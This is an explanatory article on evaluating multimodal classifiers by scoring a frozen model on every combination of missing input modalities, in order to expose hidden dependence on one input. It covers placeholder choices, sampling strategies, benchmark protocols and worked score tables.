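# Testing multimodal classifiers on every combination of missing modalities to find hidden dependence on one input

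## Why accuracy on complete inputs can hide dependence on one modality

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts cases into classes using more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, audio, or the stream from a single sensor. Developers combine modalities because different inputs carry different evidence, and they usually report the classifier's accuracy when every input is present. That accuracy does not measure how much the classifier relies on each input, so a classifier with three inputs can score well even if its answers depend almost entirely on one. A tester can detect this dependence by scoring the finished model again with each possible combination of inputs withheld.

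*MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that classify the speaker in a short video clip as positive or negative. One of its datasets, CMU-MOSI, holds 2,199 utterances by film reviewers on YouTube, with sentiment ratings from −3 to +3. The three modalities are the transcript, the sound of the voice and the video of the face. For each modality, an encoder turns the raw input into a list of numbers that summarises it. A fusion step combines the three lists, and a final layer turns the result into an answer. Fusion doesn't have to give the lists equal weight, so if the transcript is enough to get the training clips right, the network can learn very little about faces.

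Any score should be compared with the chance level, which is the score a model would get without using its inputs. Chance accuracy is 50% with two equally common classes, but it can be much higher when one class is more common than the rest. *EmbraceNet* (2019) describes a dataset from body-worn sensors with 18 classes, in which more than 70% of the samples belong to a "null" class (no obvious activity). Some models that had lost most of their sensors put practically everything into that class and still had F1 scores of about 0.7. (F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracies on each class. A model that always predicts "null" gets 100% on one class and 0% on the other seventeen, so its balanced accuracy is only 5.6%.

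### How a modality goes missing

Outside the laboratory, inputs often go missing. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists sensor limitations, cost, privacy and data loss among the causes. For example, the inclinometer (a tilt sensor) on NASA's Ingenuity helicopter failed in the temperature swings on Mars, and NASA had to patch the navigation software. Data can also be missing when the sensor works, because people decline to provide it. *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of social-network users who decline to share their location and patients who refuse a risky or invasive examination.

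Sometimes the input does not exist yet. *Mind the Gap* (Eisenhardt, Jeong and Buettner, 2026) describes skin-lesion classifiers that combine magnified photographs of the skin with microscope images of tissue. The photographs are available at screening, but the tissue images require a biopsy, which most people at screening have not had. A classifier that depends on the tissue images is therefore weakest at screening, where a doctor might first want to use it.

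Modalities can be missing in training, at test time, or both. When a modality is missing from some training examples, the model has fewer examples from which to learn it. Removing a modality at test time, as the combination test does deliberately, takes away evidence and may also give the fusion layers a kind of input that never occurred in training.

Modality dropout deliberately creates incomplete inputs during training. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues introduced it for gesture recognition in *ModDrop* (2015). It sets each modality in a training sample to zero with a certain probability, and the network must make its prediction from the rest. Over many samples, training covers many different combinations. Lin and colleagues object to testing with the same missing rate (the share of samples lacking a given modality) that was used in training. They argue that this builds advance information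 about the test into the model, whereas nobody knows beforehand how often a real microphone will fail.

### Shared, unique and complementary information

How much accuracy a classifier loses when a modality is missing depends on how information about the label is distributed across the modalities. Eisenhardt and colleagues distinguish shared, unique and complementary information, and the film reviews can illustrate all three.

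Information is shared when each modality contains it. If a reviewer beams and says "I loved it", either the words or the face would be enough to identify the sentiment. Information is unique when only one modality contains it. If a reviewer says in a flat voice and with a blank face that the ticket was a waste of money, only the transcript shows that the review is negative. Information is complementary when a model can get it only by combining modalities. If a reviewer says "Well, that was great" in a weary tone, the words alone read as praise and the tone alone could be tiredness, but together they convey sarcasm.

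Real tasks mix these cases. In the skin-lesion example, both kinds of image can show that a lesion is abnormal, but only the tissue image shows some details, such as the exact subtype.

Shared information makes dependence on one modality easy to miss. If the transcript and the face both give the answer, a model that ignores the face is just as accurate as long as the transcript is present. Ignoring unique or complementary information does lower accuracy, but the developer cannot tell from the model's score that a better one was possible.

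### Equal scores from different models

A model that ignores all but one modality can have the same accuracy on complete inputs as a model that uses every modality. *ModDrop* shows this clearly. The task was to recognise 20 Italian conversational gestures from video of each hand, motion capture of the body, and audio of the words that went with the gesture. The experimenters trained the same network with and without modality dropout, kept the other training steps the same, and then removed channels at test time.

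| Available at test time | Accuracy without modality dropout (%) | Accuracy with modality dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.77 | 96.81 |
| All but audio | 84.10 | 92.59 |
| All but video of both hands | 53.13 | 73.28 |
| All but motion capture | 38.41 | 92.82 |

The two networks have nearly the same accuracy on complete inputs, but without motion capture their accuracies differ by 54 points. The network with modality dropout still classifies nearly 93% of the gestures correctly, so the video of the hands and the audio evidently carry enough information to do this. The other network receives the same inputs but fails to match that accuracy. Both networks lose accuracy without the video of the hands, which suggests that it holds information the other inputs cannot replace.

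Sentiment models show the same problem as gesture models. *Rethinking Modality Reliability in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Observations* (Meng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports two models that differ by 0.04 points on complete input and by more than 26 without the transcript. The gap can also be small. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) compares two clinical models with nearly identical AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) on complete inputs. Averaged over all 14 incomplete combinations of four modalities, their AUROCs were 0.798 and 0.783. Similar scores on complete inputs therefore don't predict how much two models will differ when modalities are missing.

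The combination score v(S) is the performance of one fixed model on the test set when only the modalities in the set S are available. The sentiment classifier has seven scores, one for all three modalities, three for the pairs, and three for the single modalities. A model with M modalities has 2^M − 1 scores, and ordinary accuracy on complete inputs is only one of them.

A modality is dominant when removing it eliminates most of the model's performance above chance, whatever other modalities are present. A model has hidden dependence when it relies on a dominant modality even though others carry usable information, and its accuracy on complete inputs does not reveal this. The gesture network without modality dropout looks like an example. Chance accuracy is about 5% for 20 equally common gestures, so removing motion capture eliminated 58 of that network's roughly 92 percentage points above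 chance. However, most of the tests removed only one channel, so they did not check whether the loss would be as large with other combinations of modalities.

### Informative, used, or indispensable

Calling a modality "important" because a model's score falls after someone removes it conflates three questions: how informative the modality is, whether this model uses it, and whether the model still works without it.

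How informative a modality is depends on the data and the task, not on the multimodal model trained later. Researchers usually estimate it with a single-modality reference, a separate classifier that receives only that modality. Ma and colleagues did this for MM-IMDb, a dataset for predicting a film's genres from its poster and a plot description. Text was clearly more informative, with an F1 of 52.5 alone, compared with 35.0 for the image alone and 55.3 for both together.

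A model may still make no use of an informative modality. *Energy Vision-Language-Action* (Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner rather than a classifier. The model plans the use of a household battery from an image, three numerical readings and a written objective. By design, the texture of the image was the only clue to a hidden operating regime that changed the correct plan. The full model had an error of 0.3856, compared with 0.3843 without the image and 0.8628 without the language, so it gained nothing measurable from the image. The researchers trained it on only 5,000 of more than six million examples, and a longer run might have given a different result.

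In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) measure a model's reliance on one modality by shuffling that modality among the test samples, for example by pairing each question with an image from another sample. If accuracy does not change, the model was not relying on the image. They found that newer and more accurate models for answering questions about images tended to rely on the images less than their predecessors did. In medicine, *UniMod* (2026) describes a fused classifier that relied almost entirely on text for its diagnoses. Its combined prediction reached a loss (the error that training minimises) of 0.026, while the loss of its image branch stayed at 0.774.

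A multimodal model can perform poorly when one modality is missing, even if the remaining inputs are informative. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) compares text-only models with models trained on text and images, giving both the same text at test time. Without the image, the joint model did worse than the text-only model in all 27 settings. With the image restored, it did better in 26 and tied in the other. The text therefore contained enough information for better predictions than the joint models made from it alone. The paper links this to dependencies between the modalities that form during joint training. The effect was especially strong with cross-attention, a form of fusion in which the model uses information from one modality to process the other.

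Combination scores directly measure how a model performs when modalities are missing, but they are less useful for answering two other questions. *Lluna* (2026) points out that scores from a fixed model describe how that model uses its modalities and do not predict what would happen if it were retrained without one. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) object in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* that a fall in accuracy does not show whether a modality was informative in itself or only through its interaction with the rest. To know how much an ignored modality could have contributed, a tester also needs the single-modality reference.

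### From removing one sensor to testing every combination

Early tests mostly used leave-one-out, removing one modality at a time and keeping the rest, as the gesture experiments of 2015 largely did. In *Eye-CU*, Torres, Fragoso and colleagues (2016) built a system that recognises the sleeping positions of intensive-care patients from colour cameras, depth cameras and a pressure mat. They simulated hardware failure by removing each modality in turn and redistributing its weight in the decision to the others. In 2019, *EmbraceNet* instead scored its models on all 255 combinations of eight gas sensors.

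In 2022, Ma and colleagues found that transformers can also lose much of their accuracy when a modality is missing, even though they can mask out an absent input, while many older designs fail without a complete set. On Food-101, a collection of recipes with photographs, their model classified 91.9% of complete samples correctly. When only 30% of the samples had text, it classified 65.9% correctly, less than the 71.5% of a model trained on images alone. Moving the point of fusion from the first layer to the last barely changed the score on complete inputs (91.8%) but raised the score with 30% text to 69.1%. The same change hurt performance on Hateful Memes, another set of images with text, so the best place to fuse depended on the dataset.

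They also tested the jointly trained model on each modality by itself, which covers every combination when there are only two modalities. On MM-IMDb, the model scored 55.3 with both, 47.4 with text only and 35.0 with the image only, and they concluded that it had overfitted to text. This is much milder than the collapse of the gesture network, since the model kept well over half its score without any text. On Hateful Memes, where chance is 50, it scored 70.2 with both, 55.7 with text only and 54.9 with the image only, so neither modality dominated and the model needed both.

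By 2026, testing every combination of missing modalities had become an explicit protocol. In February, Lin and colleagues said developers should train a model once, without assumptions about what will be missing, and test the same weights on complete input and on fixed patterns with one or two of the three modalities removed. In March, Eisenhardt and colleagues included "all combinations of missing modalities" in every experiment in their benchmark, which for two modalities means running the test set three times. In October, *Lluna* added the case where every modality is missing, using a default prediction in place of the model's output.

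## Running the test: combinations, placeholders and sampling

To run the test, a tester needs a classifier, a test set in which every sample is complete, and a placeholder for each modality, which is whatever the model receives when that modality is missing. The procedure is:

1. Train the classifier once, and note whether the training data included incomplete samples.
2. Freeze the model. The weights, the scaling of the inputs and any decision threshold stay the same from here on.
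3. List all 2^M − 1 non-empty combinations of the M modalities.
4. Pick one combination S. In every test sample, replace each modality outside S with its placeholder.
5. Run the model on the altered test set and record the combination score v(S).
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other combination, with the same metric.
7. Train the classifier again from a different random seed and repeat steps 2 to 6 on the same test set. Report the average and the spread of each v(S).

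Step 4 applies to the whole test set, so every score is computed on the same samples and only the model's input changes. The samples must therefore be complete to begin with. *EmbraceNet*, for example, left out test data in which a sensor had already failed.

Samples with complete data can differ from those without it. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested a model that predicts which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Of 763 eligible patients, only 307 had every kind of data. About 30% of those 307 developed dementia, compared with 47% of the other 456. Scores from the complete cases might not hold for patients who actually lack a scan.

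Step 7 matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* reports three runs for each of 27 settings, and in every setting the scores varied more without the image than with it. In one setting, the standard deviation was 0.18 F1 points on complete inputs and 0.70 without the image. A likely reason is that training optimizes each run for complete inputs but doesn't constrain how it handles incomplete ones. With a fixed test set, any difference between seeds comes from training, not the choice of samples.

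### Choosing a placeholder

| Placeholder | What the fusion step receives | Models that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Zeros instead of the raw input or the encoder's output | Nearly all |
| Training average | The modality's average over the training data | Nearly all |
| Mask token | A special token that the model already has | Transformers with such a token |
| Learned null embedding | A list of numbers that the model has learned to treat as "missing" | Models trained with some inputs missing |
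| Dropped tokens | Nothing, because the model skips those positions | Transformers and similar networks |
| Skipped prediction | Nothing, because the model combines the remaining predictions | Models with a separate classifier for each modality |

How to handle a missing input depends on how the model fuses its inputs. A network that joins them all into one long list needs a number in every position, so placeholder values must stand in for a missing input. Three of the six designs in *EmbraceNet* were of this kind and received the training average. A fourth used late fusion, which trains a separate classifier for each sensor and combines their answers, so it could skip a missing sensor. The late-fusion models in *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (Mena, Ienco and colleagues, 2026) also skip missing modalities and average the predictions of the rest.

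The *EmbraceNet* architecture can also skip inputs. Its fusion step builds a list of 1,024 numbers, taking each one from a modality chosen at random. If a modality is missing, its probability of being chosen falls to zero and the others rise in proportion. For example, if one of three equally likely modalities is missing, the probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

The meaning of a zero placeholder depends on how the developer scaled the data. Mena and colleagues shift each input to have an average of zero, so a zero equals the training average. The gas-sensor readings in *EmbraceNet* run from 0 to 1, so a zero there would be the lowest possible reading. In an image, zeros are black pixels, and *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) points out that black pixels still carry information. One comparison model in *EmbraceNet* avoided the ambiguity by marking missing sensors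 with −1, a value that no working sensor could produce. During training, a random half of the sensors had their readings replaced with −1, so the model could learn what the value meant.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how much the scores can depend on these choices. The experimenters cut images of handwritten digits into left and right halves and treated each half as a modality, which gives three combinations.

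| Model | Error with both halves (%) | Left half only (%) | Right half only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined encoder outputs, zeros for the missing half | 0.95 | 15.17 | 16.06 |
| EmbraceNet, missing half skipped | 0.95 | 9.07 | 9.70 |
| EmbraceNet, also trained with halves missing | 0.95 | 3.35 | 4.31 |

The first two rows differ in both the fusion step and the placeholder, so comparing them doesn't show which change helped. The last two rows differ only in training. Half a digit evidently contains enough information for an error rate of 3% to 4%, so much of the first model's error comes from how it handles the missing half.

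A learned null embedding has to be trained on examples with missing modalities, because training doesn't update it otherwise. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) gives each modality its own learned token. When a modality is missing, the model skips that modality's encoder and uses the token instead. The tokens are trained by applying modality dropout with a probability of 15% during pretraining. *CLARGA* (2025) uses a learned embedding and also stores a record of which modalities are missing for use in the fusion step.

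Transformers process their input as a sequence of tokens. A token is a list of numbers that can stand for a word, a patch of an image or a whole modality. A tester can therefore also delete the tokens of a missing modality, or apply an attention mask that makes the model ignore them.

A mask can only remove whole tokens, so its precision depends on how finely the designer has divided the input. In *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Mendes, Pereira and colleagues (2026) predicted cancer patients' survival from clinical records, scans and gene activity. They removed only the tumour-stage variables from the clinical record. On lung cancer, balanced accuracy was 65.9% when each clinical variable had its own token and they masked the missing ones. It was 62.7% when they put a filler value in those tokens instead, and 57.4% when the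 whole record was a single token containing filler values. On kidney cancer, masking and filler values did about equally well (67.0% and 67.8%).

Filler values can work better than masking when the gaps are natural. In a lung cancer test using only clinical data, with no gaps beyond those already in the records, filler values gave a score of 66.0% and masking gave 61.6%. Mendes and colleagues suggest that the model may learn from the gaps themselves, which would make sense if doctors skip certain tests for certain patients. The gaps in a combination test are artificial, so they could mislead a model that has learned from natural ones.

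Kamalov made the most direct comparison of placeholders, using one small transformer design with five treatments of missing data: the training average, the average plus a flag marking the data as missing, statistical estimates from the patient's other data, a learned token, and dropped tokens. Averaged over 15 patterns of missing data, AUROC ranged only from 0.881 (the plain average) to 0.897 (the average with a flag), and the differences were within the confidence intervals. However, 307 patients are too few to reveal small differences. Kamalov also trained separate models for each treatment, so the result does not show how a finished model handles a placeholder that was absent from its training. An unfamiliar placeholder can itself cause errors, so a falling score may partly reflect those errors rather than dependence on the missing modality.

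The best placeholder is usually whatever the deployed system will feed the model when the input fails. If nobody knows what that is, the tester can run the whole test with two different placeholders and report both sets of scores.

### The rules and protocols of MissMAC-Bench

Training affects the scores at least as much as the placeholder does, so a fair comparison between models needs rules for both. Lin and colleagues set two principles for MissMAC-Bench, their sentiment and emotion benchmark. Training must not use any knowledge of which inputs will be missing in the test, and one model must handle complete inputs and every pattern of missing inputs with the same weights.

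The first principle follows from the paper's objection to training with the same rate of missing modalities as the test. The paper adds that simulating missing modalities wastes training data and can make training unstable. The second principle reflects real use, where nobody swaps in a different model when a microphone fails.

The first principle is hard to apply strictly. Lin and colleagues already assumed that gaps would occur when they trained several of their comparison models with randomly masked data. Two of the 27 methods they tested, CPM-Net and GCNet, are explicit exceptions to the principle because they need information about missing data during training.

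Kamalov also cites Sperrin and colleagues, who argue for the opposite approach, in which a clinical model trains with the same gaps it will meet in use. A hospital that knows which scans its patients usually lack has little reason not to do this. The two positions are compatible because the first is about comparing methods fairly and the second is about building the best model for a known setting. A model trained for one pattern of gaps may still fail on others, and testing every combination would reveal that.

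The fixed protocol, one of the benchmark's two, removes the same one or two modalities from every sample. Together with complete inputs, this covers all seven combinations, so it is the same as the combination test. Lin and colleagues print the scores for complete inputs, for the transcript alone and for voice plus face, and have released the other scores with their code.

In the random protocol, different samples lose different modalities, and there are two ways to control how many. At the level of the dataset, the benchmark sets a missing rate

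MR = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / 3N,

where N is the number of samples and kᵢ is the number of modalities missing from sample i. Every sample keeps at least one modality, so the rate cannot exceed 2/3, which the benchmark rounds to 0.7. At the level of the single sample, each modality goes missing with a probability MP between 0.1 and 0.9, and the benchmark rescales the probabilities to exclude the case where all three are gone. A further setting, MP = 1.0, means that every sample lacks at least one modality.

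If the gaps really are random, the random protocol contains no information about accuracy that the seven fixed scores lack. The expected accuracy is

Σ P(S) · v(S),

where P(S) is the probability that a sample ends up with combination S. At MP = 0.5 all seven combinations turn out to be equally likely, so the expected accuracy is simply the average of the seven scores.

That average can hide dependence on one modality. Suppose a model gets 80% right in the four combinations that include the transcript and 50% in the three that don't. Its average is about 67%, the same as that of a model that gets 67% on every combination and doesn't depend on the transcript. The random protocol is useful for estimating performance under a given mix of failures, and the benchmark also condenses its results into two summary scores, but finding a dominant modality requires the fixed protocol.

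### Testing one model or retraining it for each combination

A researcher could also train a new model for each combination of inputs and compare the models. Like the single-modality reference, this measures how much those inputs can contribute, not how well one finished model performs with them.

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* reports results that separate the two. One of its tasks is to decide whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence. A network with cross-attention had an F1 score of 86.6 with both inputs and 66.4 without the picture, a loss of 20.3 points. The researchers also trained a network of the same design with a null input in place of every picture, which scored 81.9. So only 4.8 points of the loss reflect information that a text-only model could not replace. The other 15.5, which an experiment with retrained models alone would have missed, arose because the first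 network had come to rely on the picture.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since a classifier with three modalities already needs seven models for each seed. A compromise is to train a single model on every combination. Co-Miss, one of two methods that Mena and colleagues propose, does this by computing a prediction for every combination of modalities in each training sample. Ten modalities give 1,023 combinations, and Mena and colleagues recommend the method only for fewer than ten modalities. The combination test can then check whether this training worked.

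### How the cost grows

Each additional modality roughly doubles the number of combinations. If one run through the test set takes a minute, the test takes this long for a single seed:

| Modalities | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 15 | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 255 | 4¼ hours |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 hours |
| 19 | 524,287 | 364 days |

With ten seeds, the last row takes ten years. A leave-one-out test of 19 modalities needs only 20 runs, including one on complete inputs.

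If a model has a separate encoder for each modality, the tester can reduce the work by running each encoder once, storing its output and repeating only the fusion step. With late fusion, that step only combines stored predictions, so even half a million combinations might be manageable. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses a similar shortcut for some of its placeholders, encoding a blurred or blank copy of each image once and reusing the result for every combination. The shortcut doesn't help with models that join the raw inputs before encoding them.

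Another way is to remove only the modalities that could plausibly be missing. Kamalov's model has six modalities, which would give 63 combinations. Cognitive tests and demographic details are available at any clinical visit, so Kamalov kept those two in place and removed only subsets of the other four. That leaves 15 incomplete patterns plus the complete one. This is sensible for predicting performance in a clinic, but it cannot reveal dependence on the cognitive tests, because the model always has them.

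### What a sample of combinations finds and misses

When there are too many combinations to test, the tester has to choose a sample. *EmbraceNet* could test every combination of its gas sensors, but its other dataset came from 19 body-worn sensors, which have 524,287 possible combinations. For that dataset, it tested at most 1,000 random combinations of each size. This covered every combination of one to three sensors and of 16 or more, because each of those sizes has fewer than 1,000 combinations. With 1,000 from each of the twelve sizes in between, the total was 14,319, or about 2.7% of all combinations.

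The sample covers about 26% of the combinations of four sensors but only 1.1% of the 92,378 combinations of nine.

Whether this is enough depends on how many combinations a problem affects. Suppose a model fails whenever two particular sensors are both absent, perhaps because they are the only ones on the right arm. Each sensor is absent from about half of all combinations, so both are absent from about a quarter. Eleven combinations picked at random would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one of these. The *EmbraceNet* sample is certain to include at least one, because it contains every combination of 17 sensors, including the one that lacks only this pair.

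If a problem affects a fraction f of the combinations, a random sample of about 3/f combinations has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected combination. A collapse that happens only when ten particular sensors are all absent affects about one combination in a thousand, so roughly 3,000 random combinations should be enough.

The rule does not work for very narrow problems. If the model fails on only one exact set of nine sensors, a sample of 1,000 sets of that size has a 1.1% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the tester would have to try nearly 88,000 of the 92,378 possible sets. Such a narrow failure seems unlikely in a network that uses the same weights for every combination, since adding or removing one sensor usually changes its input only a little. It is more plausible in a system with separate rules or parameters for each pattern of missing inputs.

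A tester can also run a bad combination and fail to notice it. *EmbraceNet* plots its scores by the number of available sensors, and one terrible result among 1,000 would hardly move an average. The tester should therefore keep the individual scores. The lowest of thousands of scores will be partly due to bad luck, so the worst combinations are worth rerunning with other seeds.

Newer work has not settled on a better way to sample. Mena and colleagues also test 19 body-worn sensors, and report separate averages for one sensor missing, several missing and all but one missing, but they don't report how many combinations each average covers. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses 1,000 combinations of pieces of text and image with KernelSHAP, a method that estimates how much each piece contributes to the output. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to combinations that are nearly empty or nearly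 complete, which are informative about single inputs. It could easily miss a failure specific to some middle-sized combination.

A tester could instead choose the combinations that occur most often in practice. Among Kamalov's 456 patients with incomplete data, 211 lacked only the PET brain scan, 59 lacked only the spinal-fluid test, and 166 lacked both. These three patterns cover 96% of the group, so a clinic could learn most of what it needs to know from three scores. It would learn little about dependence on the MRI scan, which only 20 patients lacked.

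The tester can also run a greedy search, which removes each remaining sensor in turn, permanently drops the one whose absence hurts performance most, and repeats until one sensor is left. With 19 sensors, this takes 189 runs after the initial run with all of them. The search would quickly expose a model that depends on a few sensors, but it can miss two sensors that substitute for each other. Removing either one alone does little harm, so the search may not drop them until many other sensors have gone. Testing all 171 ways to remove two sensors would find such pairs, but could still miss groups of three or more that do the same.

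## Reading the table of scores, and why every combination is needed

The test produces a table with one score for each combination. The table below uses invented round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A sentiment classifier receives a transcript, a voice recording and a video of the face, and labels each clip positive or negative. The two classes are equally common, so chance accuracy is 50%.

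| Available | Accuracy (%) | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Text, audio and video | 84 | 34 |
| Text and audio | 82 | 32 |
| Text and video | 82 | 32 |
| Audio and video | 60 | 10 |
| Text | 80 | 30 |
| Audio | 55 | 5 |
| Video | 55 | 5 |

The notation v(S) comes from game theory. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treats a damaged system as a cooperative game, in which v(S) is the system's performance when only the parts in S are intact, and the empty set has a value of zero. A classifier without any input still gets 50% here, so the last column shows each score minus 50, which sets the empty set to zero.

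Comparing rows that differ only in whether text is present shows how much the classifier depends on text. Adding text to audio and video raises accuracy from 60% to 84%. Adding it to either audio or video alone raises accuracy from 55% to 82%. Every combination with text scores at least 80%, while none without it scores above 60%. Adding audio raises accuracy by two points when text is present and by five when only video is. Text's Shapley value, which averages such differences over every order of adding the modalities, is 27 of the 34 points above chance.

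### When leave-one-out fails

A leave-one-out test would be enough for this classifier, because removing the text lowers the score by 24 points. The test fails when two modalities can replace each other. Another invented classifier recognises physical activities using two motion sensors on the same wrist, which record the same thing, and a microphone that adds almost nothing. Chance is again 50%.

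| Available | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All three | 90 |
| Both motion sensors | 90 |
| One motion sensor and the microphone | 90 |
| One motion sensor | 90 |
| Microphone | 52 |

The classifier is nearly useless when both motion sensors are missing, but leave-one-out testing doesn't reveal this because the classifier scores 90% whichever single input is removed. If the two sensors share a battery, a single fault could disable both.

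Biologists have the same problem when they delete genes to find out what the genes do. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) used a computer model of yeast metabolism to compare deleting one gene at a time with deleting several together. Single deletions missed at least 33% of the genes that contributed significantly to growth. The missed genes were minor, since the genes that single deletions found accounted for about 95% of growth. But for some narrower tasks, such as making one component of the cell, single deletions found only 20% of the contributing genes, which accounted for 40% of the total contribution.

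Deutscher and colleagues also give the counterargument that a gene with a backup really is less important, because random mutations are unlikely to damage both copies. The same reasoning applies to two sensors that fail independently, since if each fails 1% of the time, both fail only 0.01% of the time. It doesn't apply if the sensors share a battery, because both fail when the battery dies.

Neural networks can be misleading in the same way. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) disabled parts of a small network that played Space Invaders. One neuron seemed unimportant when they disabled it alone, but it ranked as the most influential when they analysed many combinations. In a few pairs, disabling one part damaged performance and disabling the second as well restored it. If a classifier behaved like this, leave-one-out would show the damage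 but not the recovery.

In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) make a related objection to Gat and colleagues' perceptual score, which shuffles one modality and leaves the rest intact. With more than two modalities, the score measures what a modality adds when all the others are present, which can differ from what it adds to smaller combinations.

### When single-modality tests fail

Testing each modality alone would reveal the duplicate motion sensors, because each scores 90% by itself. This test fails when the label depends on two modalities together.

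*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) includes an extreme case called XOR. Two inputs are each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is 1 if they differ. Together, the inputs carry one bit of information about the label, all of it complementary, meaning that neither input provides any of it alone. A model that has learned the rule perfectly gets 50% with either input alone and 100% with both. A tester who tried only single modalities would conclude that the model had learned nothing from either.

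Leave-one-out is misleading here in the opposite direction. Removing either input lowers the score to chance, so a tester who removed only one might conclude that the model relied on that input and ignored the other.

Another of their cases, AND, is less extreme, and shows that the metric matters too. The label is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Here 0.31 bits are shared and 0.5 are complementary, so each input is somewhat informative by itself. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this, because three quarters of the labels are 0. A model that always answers 0 is 75% accurate, and no rule based on one input can beat that. But a model that copies one input gets all of the ones and two thirds of the zeros right, so its balanced accuracy is 83%, compared with 50% for the constant answer.

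### Combining the two cheap tests

With two or three modalities, the two smaller tests, leave-one-out and single-modality, together make up the full test. With two, removing one modality is the same as testing the other alone. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* covers only a single missing modality, which is enough for models with text and images if the tester removes each in turn. With three, leave-one-out covers the pairs and the single-modality tests cover the rest.

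With four or more modalities, some combinations fall outside both tests. Suppose a monitoring system has two cameras with the same view and two microphones that record the same sound, and the label depends on picture and sound together. The table compares this system with another invented system in which any two of the four inputs are enough.

| Available | Duplicate cameras and microphones (%) | Any two inputs are enough (%) |
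|---|---|---|
| All four | 90 | 90 |
| Any three | 90 | 90 |
| One camera and one microphone | 90 | 90 |
| Both cameras | 50 | 90 |
| Both microphones | 50 | 90 |
| Any one | 50 | 50 |

The two systems have identical scores in the rows for four inputs, three inputs and one input. They differ only in the rows for pairs, where one system fails completely when it loses all sound and the other is unaffected. With the 19 body-worn sensors in *EmbraceNet*, testing all the inputs together, all but one, and each one alone would cover 39 of the 524,287 combinations.

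### How random removal dilutes the signal

Like MissMAC-Bench, *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026) and *CyIN* (2026) use both random removal and fixed combinations. Random removal alone gives only a weighted average of the combination scores.

Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), in *MissBench*, give the weights for a scheme in which each modality is independently absent with probability r and at least one always remains. The weight of combination S is

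P(S) = (1 − r)^|S| · r^(M − |S|) / (1 − r^M),

where |S| is the number of modalities in S. For the sentiment classifier with r = 0.2, the expected accuracy is

(0.512 × 84 + 0.128 × (82 + 82 + 60) + 0.032 × (80 + 55 + 55)) / 0.992 ≈ 78.4%.

The average is only 5.6 points below the score on complete inputs, although removing just the text lowers the score by 24 points. The average is this high because about 81% of the samples still have their text. The classifier gets 83.2% of those right and 58.3% of the others.

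Two of Lin and colleagues' models had similar average scores but different scores on one combination of inputs. On the CMU-MOSI film reviews, with a missing rate of 0.7, MTMD and MoMKE had F1 scores of 62.2 and 62.4. With only the voice and the face, MTMD scored 42.3 and MoMKE scored 54.7.

Pham and colleagues' main addition is to let the missing rates differ between modalities, which makes random removal more informative. They compare a shared rate with unequal rates that have the same average. With a shared rate of 0.3, the invented sentiment classifier would average 75.8%. With rates of 0.6 for text, 0.1 for audio and 0.2 for video, it would average 68.7%. The same amount of data is missing in both cases, so the second average is lower because text is missing more often.

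When Pham and colleagues made this change on CMU-MOSI, all six methods they compared lost between 3 and 13 points of accuracy. But they trained a separate model for each set of rates, so some of the loss may come from having less text to learn from. The averages also can't show which combinations caused the loss.

### Score patterns for shared, unique and complementary information

If a model makes full use of its inputs, each kind of information produces its own pattern of scores. The table shows these patterns for two modalities, A and B, where chance is 50% and the score with both is 90%. The last row shows a model that doesn't make full use of its inputs.

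| Information and model | A alone (%) | B alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, and the model uses both | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Unique to A | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Complementary | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Shared, but the model ignores B | 90 | 50 | 90 |

Real data are usually a mixture, so the patterns are less clean. One way to read them is to compare a pair's points above chance with the sum of the points for its two members. A pair that scores well below the sum suggests shared information, and one that scores well above it suggests complementary information. In the sentiment example, audio and video score five points each and ten together, which shows no sign of shared or complementary information. Text and audio score 30 and 5 separately but only 32 together, which suggests a small overlap. The comparison is only a rough guide, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and gains tend to shrink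 as it gets closer.

The scores are the same whether only A contains useful information or B does too but the model has failed to learn from it. Further tests of this one model can't distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in the data.

### What to compare a low score with

Before blaming a model for a low score, a tester should compare the score with chance, with the best score possible from the remaining modalities, and with the score of a classifier trained on those modalities alone.

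The chance level is not always obvious. When Lin and colleagues removed the transcripts from CMU-MOSI, four of their models had an F1 of exactly 42.3, and another had 25.1. These look like the scores of models that give every clip the same label. If just under 58% of the clips are negative and F1 is weighted by class size, always answering "negative" gives 42.3 and always answering "positive" gives 25.1. MTMD, one of the four models with 42.3, scored 83.5 with the transcript alone. Without the transcript, it was probably giving nearly every clip the same label, though its score could be misread as keeping half its performance.

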